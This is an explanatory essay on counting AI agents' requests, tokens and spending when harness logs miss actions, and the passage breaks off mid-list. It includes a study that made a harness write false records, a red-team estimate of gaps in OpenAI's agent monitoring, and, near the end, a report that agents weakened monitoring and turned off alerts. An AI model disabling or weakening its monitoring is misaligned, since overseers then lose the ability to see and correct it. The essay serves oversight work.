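# Monitoring AI agents' resource use when logs may miss actions

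## What an action log can miss, and why the direction of the error matters

Monitoring an AI agent's resource use means comparing how much it has consumed with a limit set by the people in charge. The resource may be requests to other computers, money, computing time, or tokens, which are the word fragments that language models read and write and the unit providers usually bill by. The comparison usually relies on a log, and logs tend to be incomplete.

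An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, running commands or sending requests. The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness reads that text, performs the step it describes and returns the result so that the model can choose its next step. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it more narrowly. His harness must run a loop of reasoning, acting and observing, give the model an interface to tools, manage what text the model receives at each moment, and include at least one control, such as a limit, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. He distinguishes this harness, which operates during the real task, from the "evaluation harness" of machine-learning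 research, which runs a system through test tasks and grades the results.

Tool calls normally pass through the harness, so it is the obvious place to record them in a list, called the action log. An action is one step by the agent, counted under a rule fixed in advance. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegation to other agents as typical candidates. Harnesses often manage the budget too. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists budget control and observability among the main aspects of harness design. The same program may therefore apply the limit and write the record people later use to judge whether the limit held.

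Suppose an agent has a limit of 1,000 outside requests a day, meaning requests to computers that its operator does not run. At the end of one day, its log holds 870 entries. If the log is complete or nearly complete, the agent stayed within its limit with about 130 requests to spare. But the operator can't tell from the count alone how many requests the log missed.

### Who reads the log

The operator, the firm or team that runs the agent, reads the log first and most often, to catch a runaway bill or an agent stuck repeating a failed step. An operator can also look at the machine while the agent is working, which an auditor usually cannot do. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that harnesses write, starts from this difference: whoever examines a disputed run was not there and has only what the harness saved. Buyers are in much the same position when a vendor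 offers its logs as evidence of good behaviour.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the purposes of these logs, which are to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to support monitoring after the system reaches the market, and to monitor its operation. The list doesn't mention counting against a limit, though such counting could serve any of these purposes. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

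These readers do not all want the same number. An operator who has promised a customer that the agent will stay under 1,000 requests would rather see a count of 870 than 1,040, and the operator's own software produced the count. Zhao therefore treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party.

### A floor without a ceiling

Write N for the true number of outside requests on that Tuesday and r for the number of entries in the log. Here r = 870 and N is unknown. Suppose that the log has only one kind of fault, missing entries, and let m be the number missing. Then

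r = N − m,

and since m cannot be negative, r ≤ N. The agent sent at least 870 requests. The log therefore puts a floor under N, and no further loss of entries can make that floor false.

The log gives no upper bound on the number of requests the agent sent. If m, the number of requests missing from the log, is 0, the agent sent 870. If m is 130, the agent used exactly its full allowance, and if m is 131, it broke the limit. The value of m could also be 5,000. The log could contain the same 870 entries in each case.

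Missing log entries can only make the logged total too low, so they can make a day over the limit look like a day under it, but never the reverse. More data doesn't correct this error. Averaging many readings helps with a thermometer that reads high about as often as it reads low, but the shortfalls from missing entries add up. Thirty days of logs give only a minimum for thirty days of activity, and the gap between the logged total and the true one can only stay the same or grow with each added day.

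The number of log entries is a floor on the agent's actions for the day only if each entry stands for a real action by that agent on that day and no action has two entries. Zhao's formal model of an audit assumes the main part of this condition, that the audited party may omit actions but never records one it did not take. This is a fair assumption for a party that wants to appear to be within a limit, since inventing requests would only raise its count. It is less safe for an operator who gains from extra entries, such as one who bills by the action or has promised at least 200 security checks a day.

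Software faults can also add entries without anyone intending it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers customers a log of the requests that reach their stored files, but describes its delivery as "best-effort" in the documentation. The record of a request may arrive long after the request, arrive twice, or never arrive. AWS says that loss and duplication are rare, but that customers should not treat the log as a complete accounting and that their usage reports may include requests missing from it.

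Let d be the number of surplus entries, those with no separate action behind them. The equation becomes

r = N − m + d,

and r is a floor only as long as d is no larger than m. If the log lost 10 entries and duplicated 40, then 870 entries correspond to 840 requests, and "at least 870" is false. A reader who knows neither m nor d has no floor and no ceiling. Late delivery can do the same damage to a daily count. A request that the agent sent at ten to midnight on Monday may reach the log on Tuesday, and an overseer who sorts entries by arrival time will charge it to the wrong day.

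Dai and colleagues name three ways a record can be wrong. An omission lowers the total, and a fabrication raises it. A rewrite does not change the number of entries, but it can change how many count toward the limit, for instance by turning an outside request into an internal one that the limit does not cover.

### Performed, recorded, kept, inspected

Before an overseer can count an action, the agent must perform it, the harness must record it, a storage system must keep the entry, and a person or program must inspect it. A failure at any of the last three stages leaves the action out of the overseer's total. Nian and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they require an auditable system to produce, preserve and expose its evidence.

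Suppose the agent made 1,040 outside requests that Tuesday. The harness recorded 935 of them, and the other 105 might have come from a script that the harness started but did not monitor. Only 870 of the records remained in storage. An overseer who searches the log for a single tool's name might find 610 and mistake that for the total.

Real logs can omit actions that an agent attempted. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks that accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the saved records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Such records are accurate in what they include, but don't show that anything is missing. Whether the gap matters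 for a limit depends on what the limit covers. The rejected calls never ran, so they would not count as outside requests, but writing them used tokens.

Losses between recording and inspection are more ordinary. In one of Zhao's teaching cases, a storage migration destroys an hour of a server's log, including the evidence that would have settled whether an email had approval. Time limits on storage also remove entries, by design. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Once a provider has lawfully deleted a day's entries, nobody can use them to recount that day's actions.

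Entries lost at inspection still exist, so the overseer who found 610 can search again and find 870. Searching can't recover the 65 entries that storage lost or the 105 that the harness never wrote, unless some other record exists. All three losses produce the same symptom, a total that is too small.

### Capture rate, completeness and integrity

The capture rate is the share of performed actions that appear in the log. On the invented Tuesday, it is 870 out of 1,040, or about 84 percent. Since none of the 870 entries is surplus, the agent stayed within its limit of 1,000 requests only if the capture rate was at least 87 percent. The overseer cannot calculate the capture rate from the log alone, because the denominator is N, the number the overseer is trying to find out.

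Nian and colleagues define a related measure, the Action Coverage Rate, as the fraction of policy-relevant actions for which at least one field survives somewhere in the record. Their model lets one entry stand for several actions, which suits an investigation but can make a count too low. An entry reading "ran the sync script" might stand for fifty outside requests. All fifty are then covered, but the total rises by only one. For a count, an action is captured only if it raises the total by one. Counting does need less detail than investigating. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. That entry is close to useless for reconstructing what happened, but it is enough to count the call.

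Completeness means that the record contains every action that happened, a capture rate of 100 percent. Financial auditors have long paired it with occurrence, which means that the recorded events really took place. Zhao takes the pair from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. A lower bound on N requires occurrence and no duplicates, while an upper bound requires completeness.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of integrity in four levels: none, append-only storage, a hash chain (each entry carries a short fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain), and digital signatures. A log with integrity can still be incomplete, but people easily confuse the two because a log that passes a cryptographic check looks trustworthy in general. Dai and colleagues tested the difference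 by making a harness called aider write false records of its own runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28, because it protected entries only from the moment of writing and they were already wrong by then. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) takes the same distinction from Zhao's work, along with the stronger result that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing from it.

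### What the overseer wants from the count

Overseers use logged totals for several purposes, and what they need to know about N depends on the purpose. To show that the agent stayed within its limit, they need an upper bound on N. In the example, the operator has to rule out that the agent sent 1,001 or more requests in a day. Detecting a breach requires only a lower bound above 1,000, not the exact figure.

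If one agent's log shows 870 requests and another's shows 910, the ranking is informative only to the extent that the two harnesses record similar shares of their agents' actions. The same caution applies to comparing one agent before and after a harness update, because a fall in the logged total may reflect a change in the logging.

The total hardly matters when reconstructing an incident. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records and sends an email, and a recipient who complains the next day that the message disclosed something it should not have. The log contains the query and the email, but it omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, was blocked by a policy check, changed the text, and got a person's approval on the second attempt. A log could capture 99 percent of the agent's actions that day and still lack the blocked attempt. Without a record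 of that attempt, an investigator cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a way around the policy check.

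## Deciding what counts as one action or one unit of resource

A count of log entries can be too low even when the log is complete, because one entry can stand for many requests. Suppose an agent may send at most 1,000 outside requests, and the harness writes one log entry for each shell command, a line of text that tells the machine to run a program. The agent runs 870 commands, and all of them are logged. Of these, 869 send one request each, and the other starts a script that downloads 500 web pages, one request per page. The agent has sent 1,369 requests and exceeded its limit, but the log has only 870 entries.

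Write kᵢ for the number of outside requests that entry i stands for, and m for the requests that no entry covers. Then

N = k₁ + k₂ + … + kᵣ + m.

Someone who simply counts entries assumes that every k is 1. The number of entries may even exceed N if some entries involve no outside request, such as a search that the harness answers from a stored copy. The capture rate also depends on the unit, so the overseer has to choose a unit before assessing how complete the log is. In this example, the log captures 100 percent of the commands but only 870 of 1,369 requests, or about 64 percent.

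### Turns, calls, commands and outside effects

In one turn, the model writes one reply, which may contain any number of tool calls, including none. A tool call may contain one or more commands, and a command may start a program whose actions the harness doesn't observe. The download above could be one turn, one tool call, one command and 500 outside effects, meaning effects beyond the agent's own machine.

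*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) sets out detailed rules for counting commands. The benchmark gives a model six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning and a single allowance to divide among them. When the model has tools, the allowance is a number of commands. The harness splits each reply into its commands and counts one unit for every command that computes something, such as running a Python program or searching a file for a word, however many operations the command contains. Simple file reads and copies don't count, nor does saving an answer or marking which problem the model is working on. Writing a program to a file therefore uses no units, but running it uses one.

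Counting commands suits a test of how models ration a limited allowance. It would measure computing poorly, because a command that adds two numbers counts the same as one that tries a million combinations. It also leaves out the model's own reasoning. In the tighter of the two settings, Claude Opus 4.8 had one counted command for each set of six mathematics problems and still solved 4.46 of them on average, probably by working most of them out in its own text.

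Counting every tool call has the opposite weakness, since many calls affect nobody outside. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated personal assistants looking after someone's affairs for 60 days. Across the same 24 simulations, Qwen made 12,553 tool calls and Fable 8,049, yet they completed almost the same number of tasks (206 and 208). Nearly 44 percent of Qwen's extra calls only recorded a risk or set a reminder to watch for something.

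A unit can also count only one of the ways an agent can use a resource. The assistants in Zhang and colleagues' simulations could directly inspect 46 of the 68 to 71 records that appeared over the 60 days. They also had a separate allowance for comparing two records, and a comparison could return facts from records they had never opened. In 15 failed cases, the researchers restored a saved state in which the inspection allowance had run out and found that a comparison still returned the missing facts. A limit on how much the assistant read would therefore have to count both operations. Similarly, a limit on outside requests that counts only the web-browsing tool misses requests the agent sends from the command line.

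### Attempts, refusals and retries

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026), a study of how written plans change what agents look up first in simulated customer service and office software, counts every attempted tool call, including errors and repeats, in both failed and successful tasks. Wang and colleagues likewise count a command against the agent's budget if it fails or times out, but not if the harness blocks it before it runs. Zhang and colleagues include rejected attempts in their totals of tool calls. An agent with 900 successful calls and 150 rejected ones would therefore have a total of 900 under Wang and colleagues' rule and 1,050 under Zhang and colleagues' rule.

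A limit that protects other people's computers needs to distinguish calls refused by the harness from requests refused by a website, because the harness stops a call before anything leaves the machine, while a website has to receive and answer a request even to refuse it. For a limit on purchases or emails, the natural unit is a completed purchase or a sent email, but timeouts make these hard to count. A payment request that gets no answer may still have gone through, so it is safer to count it against the limit until someone has checked.

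Many programs automatically resend failed requests within a single tool call, so a call that succeeds on the fourth try has sent four requests. Calls to the model itself can also be retried. Li and colleagues' software repeated identical requests after connection failures and after the provider rejected them for arriving too fast.

Refused calls are worth counting separately, but their absence doesn't show that any allowance was left. In 120 of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, which used five models accessed through the providers' APIs, the assistant always used the last of its 46 inspections between day 31 and day 39. Yet 88 of the 120 records contain no refusal for exceeding that total, because an agent that stops trying triggers none. In one run, Qwen used its last inspection on day 32 and noted on day 42 that it could not inspect newly arrived records, though it had never been refused.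 The researchers found the exhausted allowances by counting successful inspections of new records. Searching for "limit reached" messages would have missed almost three-quarters of them, and no such messages can appear where nothing enforces the limit.

### Work done by subagents

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, and hand them parts of its task. If the limit of 1,000 requests applies to each agent separately, a main agent with ten subagents can send 11,000 requests without any agent exceeding it. A limit meant to protect outside websites has to cover the main agent and everything it starts, including subagents of subagents.

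OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, the documentation for its hosted agents, describes one way to attribute work to agents. Each command entry lists the turn it belongs to, and each turn lists the subagent that ran it. If the subagent field is empty, the main agent ran the turn. To total the tokens, an operator has to add up usage across the turns of the main agent and every subagent. Long lists are split into pages, so reading only the first page gives too low a total. OpenAI also warns against treating an empty usage field as zero, because it means the amount is unknown.

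Adding up subagents' requests can also count them twice, because some harnesses may already include them in the main agent's figure. The operator must also decide whose work the limit covers. A model that checks the agent's work costs money, but its calls are not the agent's actions. Li and colleagues counted the agent's tokens separately from those of the model that played the customer, and put the calls for preparing and reviewing tasks in separate categories.

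### Tokens

Providers divide tokens into input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Cached tokens are input that the provider has processed before and can reuse at a different price. Reasoning tokens are text that the model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI counts cached tokens as part of the input and reasoning tokens as part of the output. Its example has 5,000 input tokens, including 1,500 cached tokens, and 900 output tokens, including 200 reasoning tokens, for a total of 5,900. Adding all four figures would give 7,600 because it would count the cached and reasoning tokens twice.

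Another provider might list cached tokens separately instead of including them in the input count, so the same sum would be correct for only one of the two providers. Li and colleagues handled this by keeping each provider's convention with its model. This preserves the original figures, but token totals from different providers are then not strictly comparable.

Resending earlier text has a larger effect. The harness usually sends the model the earlier conversation again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends everything, after 20 steps the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 input tokens, of which only 20,000 were new. Zhang and colleagues include this repeated text in their totals. In one set of eight simulations, Qwen used 196.6 million input tokens for 4,257 tool calls, or about 46,000 per call.

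Counting calls and counting tokens can therefore give quite different measures of the same work. In Li and colleagues' airline tasks, giving Gemini 3.8 Flash a plan raised its average number of tool calls from 10.6 to 12.4 (about 17 percent) and its average token use from 90,700 to 133,800 (47.5 percent). The increase in calls was small enough to be chance, but the range of likely values for the increase in tokens was entirely above zero.

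Even a limit on output tokens needs a rule about which output counts. In the part of their benchmark without tools, Wang and colleagues had reasoning models work on the problems first, then put their answers into the required format in a separate step. They logged the tokens from the formatting step but didn't count them toward the limit. Models without a separate reasoning channel did everything in one step, so their final answers counted too.

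### Money and time

With prices p for each kind of token, the model charge for OpenAI's example is

3,500 × p(input) + 1,500 × p(cached) + 900 × p(output).

The formula needs no separate term for reasoning tokens because the output count already includes them. It can still underestimate the bill. Some models carry an extra charge for storing text in the cache, and the usage fields don't report how many tokens were stored. The full cost also includes subagents, retries, paid tools, rented computing and other companies' services. OpenAI describes its usage figures as best-effort counts that may change later and are not a final bill. An operator can use them to notice a runaway agent during the day, but needs the provider's actual charges to determine whether the agent stayed within a spending limit.

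Elapsed time runs from the start of a task to its end, including any waiting. Li and colleagues did not use it to compare costs because it can include infrastructure pauses unrelated to the agent. Processor time is the total time that all processors spend on the work. Four processors working for ten minutes use forty minutes of processor time, while a program that waits ten minutes for a website uses almost none.

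| Purpose of the limit | Suitable unit | A unit that can come out too low |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an agent stuck in a loop | Model turns | Tool calls, since some replies contain none |
| Protecting other people's computers | Requests sent, including retries | Tool calls or commands |
| Restricting purchases or emails | Completed effects, plus unresolved timeouts | Confirmed successes |
| Staying within a provider's token quota | Tokens as that provider counts them | New text only |
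| Capping spending | Amounts charged for the whole task | The main agent's token charges |
| Meeting a deadline | Elapsed time | Processor time |
| Sharing a machine fairly | Processor time | Elapsed time, if several processors work at once |

### Why an agent's estimate is not a meter

An alternative is to ask the agent how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can predict this. It had five models work without a cap on resource use on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and the running of a simulated warehouse, and recorded what each step used. It counted tokens or turns in the first three tasks, and money, weeks and storage space in the warehouse. It then replayed each run to the same model up to a given step, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked for a lower and an upper bound on how much more it would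 use. The model could also answer that the task was impossible.

In all twenty combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Their ranges were also unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, in the warehouse, where about half of its ranges contained the true cost. Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller model specifically for this, and its ranges contained the true cost at most 47 percent of the time.

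Using the estimates to stop runs that the model declared impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens on runs that would have failed, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But even a perfect forecast cannot replace a count of what the agent has already used, which the researchers supplied in this experiment. Without that count, an agent has to rely on what its tools return, and a script that sends 500 requests may return only the word "done". Estimating also uses tokens, which is why Lin and colleagues asked for estimates in replays and not during the original runs.

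The problem is worse because the error tends to make the projected total too low. If the log shows 870 requests and the agent expects to need another 100, the projected total is 970, just inside the limit. Missing log entries make the 870 too low, and the agent's optimism tends to make the 100 too low as well.

### A counting rule for the 1,000 requests

For the agent with a limit of 1,000 outside requests a day, the operator could adopt this rule before the agent starts work:

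1. One unit is one request sent to a computer that the operator does not run. Several requests over one connection are several units.
2. A request counts when it leaves, whatever comes back. Errors, timeouts and refusals by the other computer cost one unit each, with no refund.
3. Every automatic retry costs another unit, and so does every redirect that the agent's software follows to an outside address.
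4. A call that the harness refuses before sending anything costs nothing. The operator tallies these calls separately.
5. Requests by scripts, background programs and subagents draw on the same 1,000, and each counts once.
6. Calls to the provider of the agent's own model do not count. A separate token limit covers them.
7. The day runs from midnight to midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, and the time of sending decides which day a request belongs to.
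8. If a command may have sent outside requests and nobody knows how many, the operator records the number as unknown, not as zero or one.

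## Finding where actions drop out of the count

On the invented Tuesday, the log was missing 170 of the agent's 1,040 requests. The harness never recorded 105 of them, and storage lost the other 65. An operator who knows only the total can't tell what to repair. The operator also can't tell whether tomorrow's log will be missing a similar number, since some faults remove a few entries at a steady rate and others remove nothing for weeks and then a whole afternoon's entries.

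### Actions the harness never records

A harness records an action only where its programmers have added code to log it, called instrumentation. The natural place for this code is the function that handles tool calls, because everything the model asks for directly goes through it. But when a tool call starts a script, the script opens its own connections to other computers, and the harness records only that the script started and stopped. Actions by background programs that keep running after the tool call ends, or by subagents on another machine, can go unlogged in the same way.

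OpenAI runs a system that checks its internal agents for behaviour their developers did not intend. According to IT Brief UK, the company said in an earlier account that less than 0.1 percent of traffic was outside the system's coverage, mainly in bespoke or local setups. Such figures are hard for an operator to get right, because coverage is monitored traffic divided by all traffic, and a path that nobody knows about is missing from both numbers. An operator who has fully instrumented three known paths will calculate 100 percent coverage even if there is a fourth.

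Actions can also go missing inside the harness. SWE-agent's records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues found that the harness rejected replies with several tool calls, as well as calls with an argument it could not accept, and left both out of the record. The researchers noticed only because they had kept a separate record outside the harness.

They compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with that separate account and found 33, or about 9 percent, that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote fewer than a quarter of the 365 records but nearly all of the misleading ones. Roughly a third or more of its records were therefore misleading, compared with almost none from the other harnesses. The choice of model probably matters too, because SWE-agent loses a call only when it rejects the model's reply. It could lose many calls with one model and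 none with another, so an operator who switches models may change the capture rate without touching the logging code.

The missing calls never ran, so they matter for a token limit but not for a limit on outside requests. Each refused reply can use many tokens, because the model had to read the conversation so far before writing it. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a refused reply at step 20 uses about 20,000 input tokens plus the tokens in the reply. An estimate based on the text in the saved record will miss all of these tokens. The provider's usage figures should include them, since the provider processed the request whatever the harness did with the reply.

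### Entries lost on the way to storage

If a harness logs each action after it finishes, the entry can include the result, but a crash after the request is sent and before the entry is written leaves the request out of the log. If the harness writes the entry first, a crash can leave an entry for a request that was never sent. Overcounting is safer than undercounting for enforcing a limit, but it means the number of entries is no longer a guaranteed minimum for the number of requests sent.

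How much a crash destroys depends on how often the harness saves. If it keeps entries in memory until the end of a task, a crash after 60 requests loses all 60. If it saves each entry to a file immediately, the entries survive a crash of the harness but may not survive a power failure, because operating systems usually hold new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk. Two of the harnesses that Dai and colleagues tested rewrite their whole record file at every step, so a crash partway through a write can also damage older entries unless the harness finishes a new copy before replacing the old one.

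Some systems keep a running counter instead of adding up log entries. A counter held only in memory resets to zero when the program restarts, so an agent that sends 640 requests before a restart and 400 after it ends the day with a count of 400 instead of 1,040.

Counters can also lose updates when several processes share them. To update a counter, a process reads the current number, adds one, and writes the result. Suppose the counter is at 412 and two subagents each send a request at the same moment. Both read 412 and write 413, so the counter rises by only one after two requests.

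In theory, the loss can be almost total. If ten subagents send 100 requests each, the counter can finish at 2 instead of 1,000:

1. Subagent A reads 0 and stalls before writing.
2. Subagent B completes 99 of its updates, and the other eight subagents complete all of theirs.
3. A wakes up and writes 1, which erases everything the others added.
4. B starts its last update by reading 1, then stalls.
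5. A completes its other 99 updates.
6. B wakes up and writes 2.

This exact sequence is unlikely in practice, but it shows that there is almost no limit to how far an unprotected counter can be from the true count. The risk is greatest when many subagents are busy at once. Databases and processors offer an operation that performs all three steps as one, so no other update can come in between. If each subagent also writes its own log entries, the operator can compare the counter with the number of entries. A counter well below that number has probably lost updates.

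**Sampling.** Operators also discard entries on purpose to save storage. They group the entries from one task into a trace and often keep only a fraction of the traces, such as one in ten. If the software chooses at random when each task starts, the logged total over many tasks will be close to a tenth of the true total. On a single day it can be far from a tenth, because a task that sends 500 requests adds either all 500 to the log or none.

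Other software waits until a task ends before deciding whether to keep its trace, and keeps those that contain errors or long delays. This is useful for finding faults but bad for counting, because the tasks it keeps are unlike the ones it discards. With either method, every stored trace looks complete, so an overseer who doesn't know about the setting could easily mistake the stored total for the day's total.

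**Full buffers.** Harnesses often send log entries to storage on another machine, and hold them in a memory buffer until they can be sent. When entries arrive faster than they leave, the buffer fills up, and the software must either make the agent wait or discard entries. Designers who don't want logging to slow the main work choose to discard them.

Let entries arrive at a rate of a per second for T seconds, let the connection send s per second, and let an initially empty buffer hold B entries. The number lost is

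(a − s) × T − B,

or zero if this is negative. Suppose a script sends 500 requests in ten seconds, the harness records each one, the connection sends five entries per second and the buffer holds 200. Then the log loses (50 − 5) × 10 − 200 = 250 entries. That is almost twice the 130 requests that separate the logged 870 from the limit. Averaged over the day, 1,040 requests come to about one every 83 seconds, so an operator who checks only the average will conclude that the connection has plenty of spare capacity. Once the script finishes, the buffer empties and logging returns to normal.

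**Expired retention.** Storage rules limit how long entries are kept. A rule based on age deletes whole days, so the oldest surviving entry shows where the record begins. Rules based on size are harder to notice. If a machine keeps only the latest 100 megabytes of its log, a quiet agent's entries may go back months and a busy agent's only a few hours. A busy agent can push its own morning entries out of the log by evening, most likely on the days when it sends the most requests. A central store may keep copies under a different rule, so it is worth checking there before treating the entries as gone.

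### Records that nobody has read

In 2026 OpenAI had to search its old records for actions its agents had taken on other organisations' computers. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, because its agents had gone too far on their websites during training and testing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relies largely on reporting by the Guardian, says the review covers 50 petabytes of material and costs more than $500,000 a day. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. This was the sixth Australian government website whose operators it had notified since September. The Guardian attributed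 the gap between this disclosure and an earlier one, about a Medicare statistics portal, to the volume of data OpenAI has to review.

The agents accessed the New South Wales site in June, but OpenAI did not discover this until 29 September. If OpenAI had deleted such records after 90 days, even those from 30 June would have been gone by 28 September.

A count of known incidents therefore has the same weakness as a count of log entries. It gives only a minimum, which rises as people read more of the records. The rise in September and October came at least partly from the search, so it does not show that the agents were behaving worse in those months. To see how behaviour changed, an overseer has to sort incidents by the date they happened, and remember that the reviewers may not have finished reading the records for any month.

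Counting requests should cost far less than OpenAI's review, which cost more than $15 million for thirty days. OpenAI had to work out whether activity was unintended, which can require reading a long run of steps in context. A simple program can total the requests in a log if the entries share a format and each represents one request. Most operators could afford to run such a program every night, though few could afford a review like OpenAI's.

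OpenAI has since described much faster checks on new activity. It says that its system raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model in training reaching the live internet in September, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

A system that watches for misbehaviour doesn't need to give all activity the same attention. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first screening by lightweight classifiers, which look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of the activity that passes for further review. Its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, and internal use of its coding agent, Codex, skip this screening and go straight to review by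 another model. Screening most traffic lightly is a sensible way to look for rare problems, but it would not produce a total, because ordinary requests use up a limit just as suspicious ones do. A buyer therefore still has to ask a vendor that says it monitors all of an agent's activity whether it also counts that activity.

### How coverage multiplies across stages

The losses at successive stages combine by multiplication. For the invented Tuesday, multiplying the shares that survived recording, storage and the search for a single tool's name gives

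935/1,040 × 870/935 × 610/870 = 0.899 × 0.930 × 0.701 = 0.587,

or about 59 percent. Stages that each look respectable can give a poor result together. Three stages that each pass on 95 percent leave 86 percent, and five leave 77 percent. The agent with 870 logged requests needs a capture rate of at least 87 percent to be within its limit, so three such stages are already too many.

This calculation is exact only if each share is measured on what got through the previous stage. Teams often measure their stages separately, on whatever sample they have. Suppose one team finds that 90 percent of all requests come from monitored programs, and another finds that 90 percent of all requests occur while storage is working. If storage failures are unrelated to whether a program is monitored, 81 percent of requests reach storage. If the two gaps affect the same requests, 90 percent do, and if they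 never overlap, 80 percent do. The range widens quickly as the gaps grow, and two shares of 60 percent could leave anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of requests.

Two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, produced an outside estimate of the first kind of coverage when they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) summarises the review, which one employee of each organisation carried out between 21 July and 11 August. The two reviewers had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's configuration and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' use of models the system monitored.

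Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that 99.2 percent of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. The estimate was lower, roughly 75 to 94 percent, for internal agents that used models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, OpenAI's general interface for programs that call its models. This is likely because Codex is one product, so engineers can attach monitoring once, while any program an employee writes can use the Responses API.

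Eligible traffic is covered only if it reaches the monitor and the monitor examines it. If, for illustration, 95 percent of eligible traffic were examined, coverage would fall from 99.2 to about 94 percent for Codex, and from 75–94 to about 71–89 percent for the other agents. These percentages are shares of traffic, not of actions. If the unmonitored programs sent more outside requests than the monitored ones, the share of requests covered would be even lower.

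The reviewers considered the 75–94 percent estimate substantially uncertain in both directions, so the true figure could be below 75 percent or above 94 percent. All the figures describe the system on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. According to Business Today, OpenAI later claimed that it now monitors all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, along with internal Codex use. The review did not test that expanded system.

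Outsiders also can't recalculate the estimates. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what had been removed. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

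### Random loss, bursts and loss that depends on the agent

Two logs can both lose 5 percent of their entries on average, yet a single day's total can be much more reliable in one than in the other. Suppose first that each of the 1,040 requests has a 5 percent chance of going missing, independently of the others. On average 52 will be missing, and on nearly every day the number will be between 35 and 70. Last month's loss rate is then a good guide to today's.

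Now suppose the entries travel to storage in 20 batches of 52, and each batch has a 5 percent chance of being lost entirely. The average loss is still 52 entries a day. But the log is complete on 36 percent of days, and on about 7.5 percent of days it loses at least three batches, which leaves 884 entries or fewer for the 1,040 requests the agent sent. If entries were lost independently at the same average rate, a loss this large would practically never happen. Crashes, broken connections and storage failures all tend to remove entries in bursts. A burst may leave a gap in the timestamps, but an hour when the agent was idle also leaves a gap.

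In the third pattern, the chance that an action appears in the log depends on what the agent does. Suppose the log captures every request made through the web-browsing tool and none made by scripts. On Monday the agent sends 930 requests through the tool and 20 by script. On Wednesday it sends 700 through the tool and 500 by script. The logged total falls from 930 to 700, while the true total rises from 950 to 1,200. The log captures 98 percent of requests on Monday but only 58 percent on Wednesday, so even a careful measurement of Monday's capture rate would not give the right correction for Wednesday. An operator relying on the log would conclude that the agent made fewer requests on Wednesday, when it actually made more and exceeded its limit.

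SWE-agent's missing calls follow this pattern, since they depend on how the model writes its replies. So does sampling that keeps only tasks with errors. Full buffers and storage limits cause bursts of missing actions, but these also depend on the agent because heavy activity sets them off. Crashes can have the same effect if the agent's work uses up the machine's memory. In all these cases, the log tends to be least complete when the agent is busiest, which is when the limit on its resource use matters most.

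These losses can occur without the agent interfering with the monitoring, but agents have done that too. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened its monitoring and turned off alerts. A trial on ordinary tasks may not reveal this kind of loss, because the capture rate can look normal until the agent changes the monitoring.

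## Deciding which conclusions a short count still supports

Missing entries can only make a total too low. If an agent is limited to 1,000 requests, a log with 1,001 genuine and distinct requests proves that it broke the limit, but a log with 870 doesn't prove that it complied. Most other conclusions people draw from logs also either hold despite missing entries or require a complete log, though it isn't always obvious which.

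### Fixing the claim before anyone reads the log

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version
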